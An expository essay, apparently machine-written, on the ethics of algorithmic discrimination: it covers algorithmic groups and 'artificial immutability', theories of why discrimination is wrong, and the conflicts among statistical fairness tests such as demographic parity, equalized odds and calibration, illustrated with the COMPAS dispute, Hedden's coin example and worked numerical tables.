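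Ana's case illustrates his worry about opacity. People have been able to argue for decades about whether employers may consider pregnancy because they knew that employers were considering it. But if Ana learns only that her risk is 11 per cent, she has nothing to object to. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that indirect discrimination can stay hidden from both the organisation and the victim. Even customers who know that an algorithm made the decision would struggle to find out whether it discriminates.

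Loan officers can be opaque too, and don't always know their own reasons. But researchers can run a model again with a single detail changed, which is how Karvonen and Marks discovered the influence of names. If outsiders can test a model this way, they can discuss how it treats women even if it is opaque.

This reply works only if the investigator knows which trait to vary. Nobody would think to test for a trait that has no name, and people can't deliberate about whether it is acceptable to treat someone worse because of it. Heinrichs's worry is therefore most serious for groups that exist only in a model's classifications.

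### Groups that only a model recognises

Suppose the bank's model also adds 3 points for applicants who scroll through the loan form in short bursts and pause before the last page. These applicants come equally from both sexes and every ethnic group. On the social salience view, the bank can't commit group discrimination against them, because scrolling habits don't affect how people treat one another in other settings. Sangiuliano describes a prevailing view of indirect discrimination that also excludes them. It requires the disadvantage to track past direct discrimination against the group, and people have never faced such discrimination for how they scroll.

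Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, uses "algorithmic groups" to mean groups that an algorithm sorts people into and that don't correlate with a protected attribute. If they did, lawyers could treat them as proxies for that attribute. Some of these groups are easy for people to describe, such as dog owners, video gamers or sad teenagers. Others are defined by things no human observer can interpret, such as mouse movements, electronic signals or the pixels in a picture.

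She finds that existing law gives these groups almost no protection. The European Court of Justice has long resisted adding new grounds to the protected list. Algorithmic groups typically lack the features that justify protection, such as a history of oppression. They also don't suffer the wrong that the law is meant to prevent, because the people who build or use the model need not believe that people who scroll in bursts are worth less than others. If the purpose of the law is to bring disadvantaged groups up to the level of others, it may be impossible to say whose level that is.

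Wachter argues that they deserve protection anyway. Theories of equality law disagree about much, but share a commitment to people's basic freedoms and their access to goods and services. People need predictable criteria to steer their own lives. A pupil who knows that universities select by grades can study harder, but an applicant who doesn't know that scrolling matters can do nothing about it. For her, the trait might as well be one she was born with. Wachter calls this "artificial immutability" and identifies five sources of it:

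| Source | In the scrolling case |
|---|---|
| Opacity | The applicant doesn't know what the model uses |
| Vagueness | She hears that "online behaviour" counts, which is too little to act on |
| Instability | The bank retrains the model, and next month a different pattern counts |
| Involuntariness and invisibility | She neither controls nor notices how she scrolls |
| Lack of a social concept | There is no word for the group, so she can't recognise that she belongs to it |

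Wachter wants the law to pay more attention to whether people have control over the criteria for decisions about them. She connects this with her earlier work on a "right to reasonable inferences".

One reply is that such treatment can be unfair without being discrimination. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) is compatible with this reply, because it distinguishes discrimination on protected grounds from other unfair differentiation that the law may not cover. Someone who gives this reply can support stricter rules on lending but think they don't belong in discrimination law.

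The comparative view of discrimination supports the reply. Every applicant to the bank, including those who get loans, faces a criterion they can't see or control. A successful applicant was lucky in how she scrolled. The complaint about losing control therefore doesn't depend on anyone else being treated better, and would remain if the bank refused everybody on grounds nobody could discover. It resembles the complaint of citizens in a state where nobody may vote.

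Immutability was already a doubtful test of discrimination for ordinary traits, and it is also hard to apply to algorithms. Reinhardt (2024), in *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?*, observes that every algorithm has to make distinctions to work. If each distinction that people can't foresee created a protected group, judges would have to examine nearly everything a model does.

However, the reply is less convincing if many companies use the same pattern. People who scroll in bursts might then pay more for insurance, lose job interviews and fail to rent flats. They would be at a disadvantage in many areas of life, which is a large part of what makes race and sex important. But nobody would perceive them as a group, so they wouldn't be socially salient, and the social salience view would exclude them however badly they fared. The group disadvantage view and the unrestricted view could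 both include them.

If only one bank uses the scrolling rule, it seems better to call the rule unfair and reserve the term "group discrimination" for other cases. If the same people were refused everywhere, Wachter would have a strong case for extending the law, though that case would rest more on their accumulated disadvantage than on their lack of control.

### Explaining the wrong

It is also hard to say what makes algorithmic discrimination wrong when it does occur. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks that the harm, disrespect and social-relations accounts all have problems explaining this, and Ana's refusal shows the problem with each.

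A harm account needs a baseline. Suppose the bank's loan officers used to refuse 300 of every 1,000 women, and the model refuses 200. Women are better off than under the old system, but Ana may be one of the few whom an officer would have accepted. If she would have defaulted, the refusal may have spared her a debt she couldn't pay. Harm accounts that look at the position of whole groups avoid some of these problems, but one refusal makes almost no difference to the position of women. Davies and Douglas add that a difference between groups isn't always bad. Men are more likely than women to reoffend, and it isn't obvious that anything is wrong with predictions that reflect this.

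Disrespect accounts usually require that someone gave Ana's interests too little weight. The model weighs nobody's interests, and the bank's managers may have cared about women as much as about men. Reinhardt notes that if discrimination were wrong only when somebody intended to demean others, algorithms would be exempt. She also describes "emergent discrimination", in which harmless-looking proxies combine during training into a pattern that no developer intended.

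The disrespect might instead lie in carelessness. Moreau has argued that people who discriminate indirectly are often negligent, because they fail to treat the interests of the disadvantaged group as equally important. This account fits a bank that never checked how its model affects women, but not one that checked carefully, found the part-time rule, and kept it because every alternative it tried was worse for women.

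Reinhardt prefers Hellman's theory that discrimination is wrong when it demeans, because it requires neither intention nor awareness. Under apartheid, South African prisons made prisoners classed as black wear shorts, while other prisoners wore long trousers. Shorts were practical in the heat, but they marked grown men as boys, whatever the guards or the prisoners thought. To explain why demeaning someone is wrong, Reinhardt adds an argument from Kant that people owe everyone respect. The theory applies well to the sex rule, since holding a woman's sex against her has a familiar meaning. It is less clear that a combination of purchases, which nobody at the bank has noticed, expresses anything.

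Accounts based on subordination don't require intentions or messages. *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination* (2022) applies structural theories of racism to proxies, since these theories concern unequal power and not only individual choices and bad intentions. Eidelson similarly argues that inequality does special damage when it follows lines such as race and sex, because it feeds stereotypes and concentrates hardship in the same families and neighbourhoods. Accurate selection predictably reproduces such patterns, so it is open to this objection even when an omniscient decision-maker always picks the candidates who would do best.

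As Eidelson recognises, this objection isn't really about algorithms, or even predictions. It applies equally to the sex rule and the shopping rule, which refuse exactly the same women, and it explains why deleting the sex column would achieve nothing. But it concerns the future of the whole society, and gives Ana no complaint of her own.

According to Hellman's idea of compounding injustice, a bank wrongs someone if it takes an earlier injustice against her, or its effects, as a reason to make her still worse off. If Ana works part time because a previous employer refused to promote mothers, the bank's part-time rule adds to that injustice. If she works part time because she prefers shorter hours, there is no earlier injustice to add to, even though the bank applies the same rule with the same result. Eidelson thinks it is a mistake to let so much depend on the history of each person's disadvantage.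 He thinks the question should be whether the bank's decisions will deepen the pattern of disadvantage.

Neither argument applies to people who scroll in bursts. They have suffered no earlier injustice that the bank could compound, and refusing them does not change the position of women and racial minorities.

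## Which comparison does each statistical test of fairness make?

It is often unclear whether a model has reasons at all, so computer scientists usually compare how its predictions turned out for different groups, which they can do without knowing how the model works. Unlike counterfactual fairness, most of these tests also don't require a theory of what race or sex has affected. The best-known tests make one of three comparisons, each between different sets of people.

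Suppose a court uses a tool that rates defendants as high or low risk for reoffending. In both group A and group B, 60 per cent of those rated high risk reoffend, as do 20 per cent of those rated low risk. Each group has 100 members, but the tool rates 75 people in group A as high risk and 25 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High rating, reoffend | 45 | 15 |
| High rating, don't reoffend | 30 | 10 |
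| Low rating, reoffend | 5 | 15 |
| Low rating, don't reoffend | 20 | 60 |

Demographic parity compares all members of one group with all members of the other. It requires the tool to give the same share of each group a high rating, much as equal selection rates require an employer to hire the same share of each group. Here the tool gives a high rating to 75 per cent of one group and 25 per cent of the other, so it fails the test.

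Equality of error rates compares people whose behaviour turns out to be the same. Of those who don't reoffend, the tool wrongly gives a high rating to 30 of 50 in group A (60 per cent) and 10 of 70 in group B (14 per cent), which are the false positive rates. Of those who do reoffend, it wrongly gives a low rating to 5 of 50 in group A (10 per cent) and 15 of 30 in group B (50 per cent), which are the false negative rates. The test requires both rates to be the same across groups, a condition called "equalized odds" in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) and elsewhere. The tool fails this test too. Both differences favour group B because, as *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* points out, a false positive is bad for the offender and a false negative is good.

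Calibration compares people with the same rating. It requires that they reoffend at the same rate whichever group they belong to. The tool passes because, in both groups, 60 per cent of people with a high rating and 20 per cent of people with a low rating reoffend. A stricter version also requires the score to match the rate, so that 60 per cent of people with a score of 0.6 reoffend.

A man in group A who gets a high rating but would not have reoffended has a different comparison group under each test. Under demographic parity, it is all 100 members of group B. Under equality of error rates, it is the 70 who don't reoffend, most of whom got a low rating. Under calibration, it is the 25 who got a high rating. He has a strong complaint under the first two tests and none under the third.

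### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 journalists at ProPublica, an American news organisation, accused a real tool, COMPAS, of bias for this kind of reason. Courts use its scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, based the scores on 137 questions, none of them about race.

*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) recounts the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe over COMPAS. ProPublica compared error rates. It found that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants, while white defendants more often got a low rating and then reoffended. Northpointe defended the tool's calibration, replying that Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend.

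The base rate, which is the share of a group that has the outcome the tool predicts, also differed between the two groups. In Northpointe's main sample, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants had reoffended. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved that when base rates differ, only a score that predicts perfectly can be calibrated within each group and also have balanced errors. Alexandra Chouldechova proved a similar result for tools that give only yes-or-no predictions.

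The problem predates the software. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026), researchers in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that the definitions could not all hold at once.

### Why the tests conflict

The conflict follows from the counts in the table. Let p be a group's base rate and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of people with a high rating who reoffend. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates.

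In a group of 100, the tool correctly gives a high rating to 100 × p × (1 − FNR) reoffenders. For each of them, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV people with a high rating who don't reoffend. To get the false positive rate, we divide the number of these people by everyone who doesn't reoffend, which is 100 × (1 − p). This gives the formula in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026):

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

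For group A this is 1 × 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.6, and for group B it is 3/7 × 2/3 × 0.5 = 0.14. The middle term is the same because a high rating is equally reliable in both groups. The first term differs because the base rates are 50 and 30 per cent. If we also made the false negative rates equal, the false positive rates would have to differ.

One can equalise the errors instead, but then calibration fails. Suppose another tool gives a high rating to 80 per cent of reoffenders and 20 per cent of everyone else, in both groups. In group A, 50 people get a high rating and 40 of them (80 per cent) reoffend. In group B, 38 people get a high rating and 24 of them (63 per cent) reoffend. A judge who treats every high rating alike would treat people with different risks as equally dangerous.

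A compromise is to keep a score calibrated and equalise only one kind of error. Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, showed that this is possible but works no better than randomising some of an existing tool's predictions.

Smola and Smola show that demographic parity also conflicts with each of the other tests. If a score is calibrated in the strict sense, its average in each group equals that group's base rate. In the example, these averages are 50 and 30 per cent, so the two groups can't have the same mix of scores. The second tool has equal error rates but still gives a high rating to 50 people in one group and 38 in the other. It could make these numbers equal and keep the error rates equal only by flagging reoffenders no more often than anyone else, which would make it useless.

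Even a tool that never made a mistake would fail demographic parity, as *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) notes. It would give a high rating to 50 people in group A and 30 in group B. That is a good reason not to use demographic parity to test whether the *predictions* are fair. Demographic parity may still be a reasonable goal for the court's decisions if the difference in base rates results from injustice.

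### What a definition of discrimination supports

The conflict matters more because no single comparison is the right one for detecting discrimination. None of them detects direct discrimination, because they are calculated from ratings and outcomes, which don't show why anyone got a particular rating. For indirect discrimination, the natural starting point is demographic parity. If a neutral tool gives many more people in group A a high rating, the court must justify using it. The court could then cite calibration as evidence that a high rating predicts reoffending equally well in both groups. That is a reason to think the ratings are useful, but it doesn't fully justify detaining people because of them.

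Loi and Heitz make the most careful attempt to derive a statistical test of fairness from a definition of discrimination. They treat an algorithm as unfair if using it is discrimination in Lippert-Rasmussen's sense, and focus on the clause about whether acts of this type make a group worse off. They conclude that the right comparison depends on what people do with the score.

In one of their cases, Ann and Bob use a service that estimates how likely they are to enjoy a film. Its scores are accurate for women but not for men. Each gains 1 unit from watching a film they like, loses 1 from watching one they dislike, and gets 0 from not watching. If the true probability of liking a film is p, the expected gain from watching is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so watching makes sense only when p is above one half. If Bob sees a score of 0.7 when his true probability is 0.4, he watches the film and can expect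 to lose 0.2. Over many films, Bob does worse than Ann, and men do worse than women.

Equal error rates would not protect Bob. Suppose the service wrongly recommends the same number of films to men and women, but men typically have a 10 per cent chance of liking these films and women a 40 per cent chance. The expected loss per film is then 0.8 for men and 0.2 for women. Loi and Heitz conclude that the lack of calibration discriminates against men.

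In Loi and Heitz's other case, a judge uses risk ratings to decide on parole. They assume that the only harm is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. The judge begins with a calibrated score but uses different cutoffs for men and women so that the error rates are equal. A high rating now means something different for each sex. Still, men and women who would not have reoffended are equally likely to stay in prison, so Loi and Heitz say neither sex is worse off and there is no discrimination.

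That conclusion depends on which people we average over. The second tool in the court example has a false positive rate of 20 per cent in both groups, but it wrongly flags 10 of the 100 people in group A and 14 of the 100 in group B. If we average over all defendants, rather than only those who would not have reoffended, group B does worse. Loi and Heitz note this in a footnote and describe another rule that would equalise the average. Under either rule, the judge can avoid discrimination even if the ratings are not calibrated.

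The different cutoffs are a more serious problem. If men reoffend more often, the judge will probably have to use a higher cutoff for men to equalise the false positive rates. A woman could then stay in prison because of her sex, at a risk level at which a man would go free. It is hard to see why she should accept this on the grounds that women are no worse off on average. Lippert-Rasmussen's definition gives this result because of its clause about effects on groups, which may be a reason to doubt the clause rather than approve of the cutoffs.

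Still, the general lesson that the choice of test depends on context seems right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* likewise recommends different tests for different uses. Equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a further check, and equal false positive rates may matter most for detention, where a false positive takes away someone's freedom. Calibration matters most for a clinical score that a doctor interprets using a single cutoff.

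### Hedden's coins

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden considers eleven of these tests and argues that a perfectly fair algorithm can violate all but calibration, even if base rates are equal. He therefore thinks most of them are not requirements of fairness in general.

He imagines that each person receives a coin at random and then goes to one of two rooms, also at random. Each coin is labeled with its true probability of landing heads. The algorithm predicts heads if the labeled probability is above 0.5 and tails if it is below. It ignores which room the person is in, and no other method could be expected to predict as well.

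In the case he describes, room A has 12 people whose coins are labelled 0.75 and 8 whose coins are labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with 0.6 and 10 with 0.4. The coins land heads as often as expected from their labels.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins that land heads | 50% | 50% |
| People for whom the algorithm predicts heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
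| Predictions of heads that are correct | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm violates demographic parity and equality of error rates, yet nobody has been treated worse because of their room. It makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to fair, so their results are harder to predict. It is still calibrated, because a label of 0.6 means a 60 per cent chance of heads in either room. The last row shows that a calibrated algorithm's yes-or-no predictions can be more reliable for one group than for another. Calibration and equal reliability were the same for the court's high rating because that tool gave everyone it flagged the same score.

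Hedden adds that an unfair result may have a cause other than the algorithm. If a congestion charge falls heavily on the poor, the city can keep the charge and cut taxes for low earners. Similarly, a court might keep an accurate prediction but respond to it differently. He also grants that an algorithm's designers often have no power over tax or sentencing policy, in which case they may have good reason to change the algorithm.

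*People are not coins*, a reply to Hedden that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises, accepts that these tests are not necessary for fairness in every system. But it argues that his argument doesn't apply to most automated decision systems in use, and that some of the tests might be necessary for some of those systems. Hedden acknowledges that race, unlike a room, affects people's lives and the features an algorithm uses. He needs only one fair algorithm that fails a test to show that the test isn't always necessary. But a court needs to know whether the test is a good guide for the particular algorithm and defendants before it, and Hedden's coin example can't show that.

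### Does calibration deserve its special place?

Hedden's example doesn't count against calibration, but it doesn't show that fairness requires calibration either. Calibration also isn't enough for fairness. A tool could ignore everything about defendants except their group, and give everyone in group A a score of 50 per cent and everyone in group B 30 per cent. If those scores matched how often the predicted outcome occurred in each group, the tool would be perfectly calibrated for both groups, even though it judged everyone entirely by group.

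Hedden also considers a case in which the coins have no labels, and the algorithm knows only that every coin in room A has a 10 per cent chance of heads and every coin in room B a 30 per cent chance. The algorithm can then be calibrated only if it uses people's rooms. Calibration therefore conflicts with the requirement to ignore group membership, and Hedden would be inclined to give up that requirement.

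*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* questions whether calibration is necessary by comparing algorithms with ordinary hiring. An interviewer's good impression may predict success better for one group than for another, but people don't usually think that this alone makes the hiring unfair. If they are right, it is hard to see why an algorithm should have to meet a stricter standard.

The philosopher Benjamin Eva offers a counterexample in which an insurer's algorithm scores drivers by their credit records. At one score, old drivers are safer than young drivers, so the algorithm is too harsh on old drivers. At another score, it is too lenient on them. Eva thinks the algorithm treats neither age group unfairly because the two errors offset each other. He prefers a test he calls base rate tracking, which requires any difference between groups' average scores to correspond to a difference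 between their base rates. The court's first tool passes this test because the average risks it assigns are 50 and 30 per cent.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, replies that an old driver with good credit still gets too harsh a score. It is little comfort to him that the algorithm is called fair because old drivers with bad credit get too lenient a score. Hu also rejects the main argument for calibration, that it makes a score "mean the same thing" for everyone. People belong to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of those groups and not for others.

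Hu imagines that Emily, a white woman aged 20, gets a score of 8 from an algorithm that is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex. Here is the share of people with a score of 8 who have the predicted outcome, in four groups to which she belongs:

| Emily's group | Share with the outcome |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| People aged 20 | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women aged 20 | 70% |

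We can't use calibration by race to decide which of these percentages to apply to Emily. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Checking more groups helps make predictions accurate, but only a perfect predictor can be calibrated for every group, because we can always define a group of just the people the algorithm gets wrong. If we already knew the right group for each person, we could look up that group's probability and would not need calibration to interpret the score.

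Hu's objection undermines the idea that calibration by race guarantees fair treatment for each individual, but a failure of calibration still matters. If a score of 8 meant an 80 per cent risk for white defendants and a 50 per cent risk for Black defendants, a court would have an urgent reason to find out why, even though both figures might be wrong for a particular defendant. Hu allows for this diagnostic use of calibration.

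Adding more tests would not solve the problem. Smola and Smola prove that, even when base rates are equal, an algorithm can pass every test on a finite list while the groups' data still differ in a way that some further test would detect. But not every difference in data is unfair (the coins in Hedden's two rooms differ too), so one still has to decide which differences matter.

### Hellman's defence of comparing errors

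Hellman argues that calibration is mainly relevant to what a judge should believe, whereas fairness usually concerns what the judge does. What to do also depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a bat has been in the house, a doctor may recommend rabies injections for a baby who is very unlikely to be infected, because untreated rabies is fatal. A juror who is 75 per cent sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but hold him liable if Bill sues, because convicting an innocent person is a much worse mistake than wrongly making him pay damages.

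Hellman therefore suggests comparing the *ratio* of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. The ratio is 60/10, or 6, in group A and 14/50, or about 0.3, in group B. The court seems to treat a wrongful detention as a minor mistake in group A and a grave one in group B. In Hellman's words, it should not "treat blacks like terrorists and whites like Englishmen".

But Hellman warns that this appearance can be misleading. The tool may apply the same standard to everyone and still produce these ratios, because more people in group A are at high risk. She therefore says that unequal ratios don't amount to unfairness, though they suggest it when people have mistreated one of the groups in the past. The ratios give us two reasons to look more closely.

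One problem is that the data may be wrong. Courts usually know who was arrested, which may differ from who committed a crime. In a 1976 case about Oklahoma's drinking age, Justice William Brennan doubted statistics showing that young men drove drunk more often, because the police might arrest reckless young men but escort young women home. Suppose half of each group in the court example actually reoffends, but the police catch all the reoffenders in group A and only 60 per cent of those in group B. The recorded base rates would be 50 and 30 per cent. The tool would look calibrated only because it was checked against arrest records.

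Unequal ratios may also indicate that the tool is compounding an earlier injustice. For example, leaving school early may accurately predict reoffending, but Black defendants may have left early because their schools were bad.

Hedden's example doesn't refute Hellman's view. The ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B without any unfairness, but Hellman doesn't claim that equal ratios are necessary, and people in room B have no history of being mistreated. Loi and Heitz's film case is a better objection to her claim that calibration has little to do with fair treatment. In that case, men lose out because they act on scores that mislead them about their own preferences.

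Hellman's own example of poor accuracy is an exam that measures men's knowledge less well than women's. If it gives some men undeserved high marks, a well-prepared man can't distinguish himself from them. But if employers don't know which candidates are men, a well-prepared woman can't distinguish herself from them either, so Hellman thinks the man has no complaint of sex discrimination. The film case differs because only men are harmed.

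The legal scholar Aziz Huq would widen the comparison to include a tool's benefits to potential victims as well as its harms to defendants, because much violent crime has a victim of the same race as the offender. In the court example, group A has 30 wrongful high ratings and group B has 10, but group A has only 5 reoffenders who were rated low, while group B has 15. If most victims belong to the offender's own group, group A might be better off overall.

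Hellman thinks the comparison should include only the people the tool scores. She seems right when the complaint comes from a wrongly detained defendant. It doesn't help him that his neighbours are safer, just as other women's benefits didn't help Jacqueline Jaramillo in *Geduldig*. Huq's comparison is more useful for deciding whether a city should adopt the tool.

Hellman would rather reduce errors than trade one kind for another. She suggests that an algorithm might use race to decide which other information is relevant. Unstable housing, for instance, may predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black defendants, and a model that ignores race can't account for that difference. She argues that American law allows more of this use of race than developers assume.

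### Groups that are not interchangeable

Each test's calculations are the same whether A and B are Black and white people, women and men, or old and young people. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, argues that researchers on fair machine learning have relied too much on being able to swap groups in this way. They often write "A" for a protected attribute, add "e.g., race or gender", and never again consider which attribute it is.

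The results can be absurd. Wang describes a set of sentences that test language models for stereotypes. One says that women should not work in science and technology, but the set's creators also inserted every other group into the same sentence. The set therefore also tests whether a model agrees that Asians should not work in science, which is close to the opposite of the usual stereotype.

Wang asks researchers to justify applying a method designed for one trait to another, but doesn't want a separate method for every group. Applying the usual measure of the pay gap between men and women to disabled people, for example, could draw attention to their low pay. The table sets out what a comparison would need for four traits, based on the differences Wang describes.

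| Trait | Common simplification | What a better comparison would need |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Black and white people only, often with national figures as the baseline | Other racial groups, local population figures, and a way to count multiracial people, perhaps in more than one group |
| Sex and gender | Men and women only, with labels that never change | Up-to-date labels, and a place for non-binary people that doesn't count them as both men and women |
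| Age | Arbitrary age bands | Cutoffs that fit the purpose, such as 40 for American employment law, and labels that change as people age |
| Disability | Disabled people as one group | Attention to different disabilities, better labels that protect privacy, and interviews when groups are too small for statistics |

For race, it can matter a lot whether the comparison uses local or national figures. American Indians and Alaska Natives are about 3 per cent of the US population but about 22 per cent of Alaska's. For disability, an average over the whole group is especially likely to mislead. If a hiring tool works well for wheelchair users but badly for deaf applicants, the error rate for disabled people as a whole might look normal. Many disabilities also don't show up in the data, and researchers can't guess them from a name, as they often do with race and sex.

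American courts also require a stronger justification when a government classifies people by race than when it classifies them by sex. A public agency might therefore be able to defend using separate cutoffs to equalise error rates between men and women, but not between Black and white people.

Wang's approach gives researchers more choice of groups, so they could pick the ones that make a model look good. It is therefore important that they explain, as Wang asks, why a difference between those groups would be harmful. One test of language models checks for bias by age and sex in decisions ranging from approving a loan to going on a date. Most people think a bank should ignore a customer's sex, but few think people should ignore it when choosing whom to date.

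Wang's longest example is a chatbot that teaches algebra. Boys and girls should probably get the same treatment, so a test could swap a pupil's sex and check that the lesson stays the same. The same test for race might penalise a good tutor, because some pupils learn better from problems that fit their language and culture. For age, the chatbot has to suit teenagers without talking down to adults. Wang thinks the most relevant trait is probably learning ability, and identical lessons would be a poor standard of fairness for pupils who differ in it.
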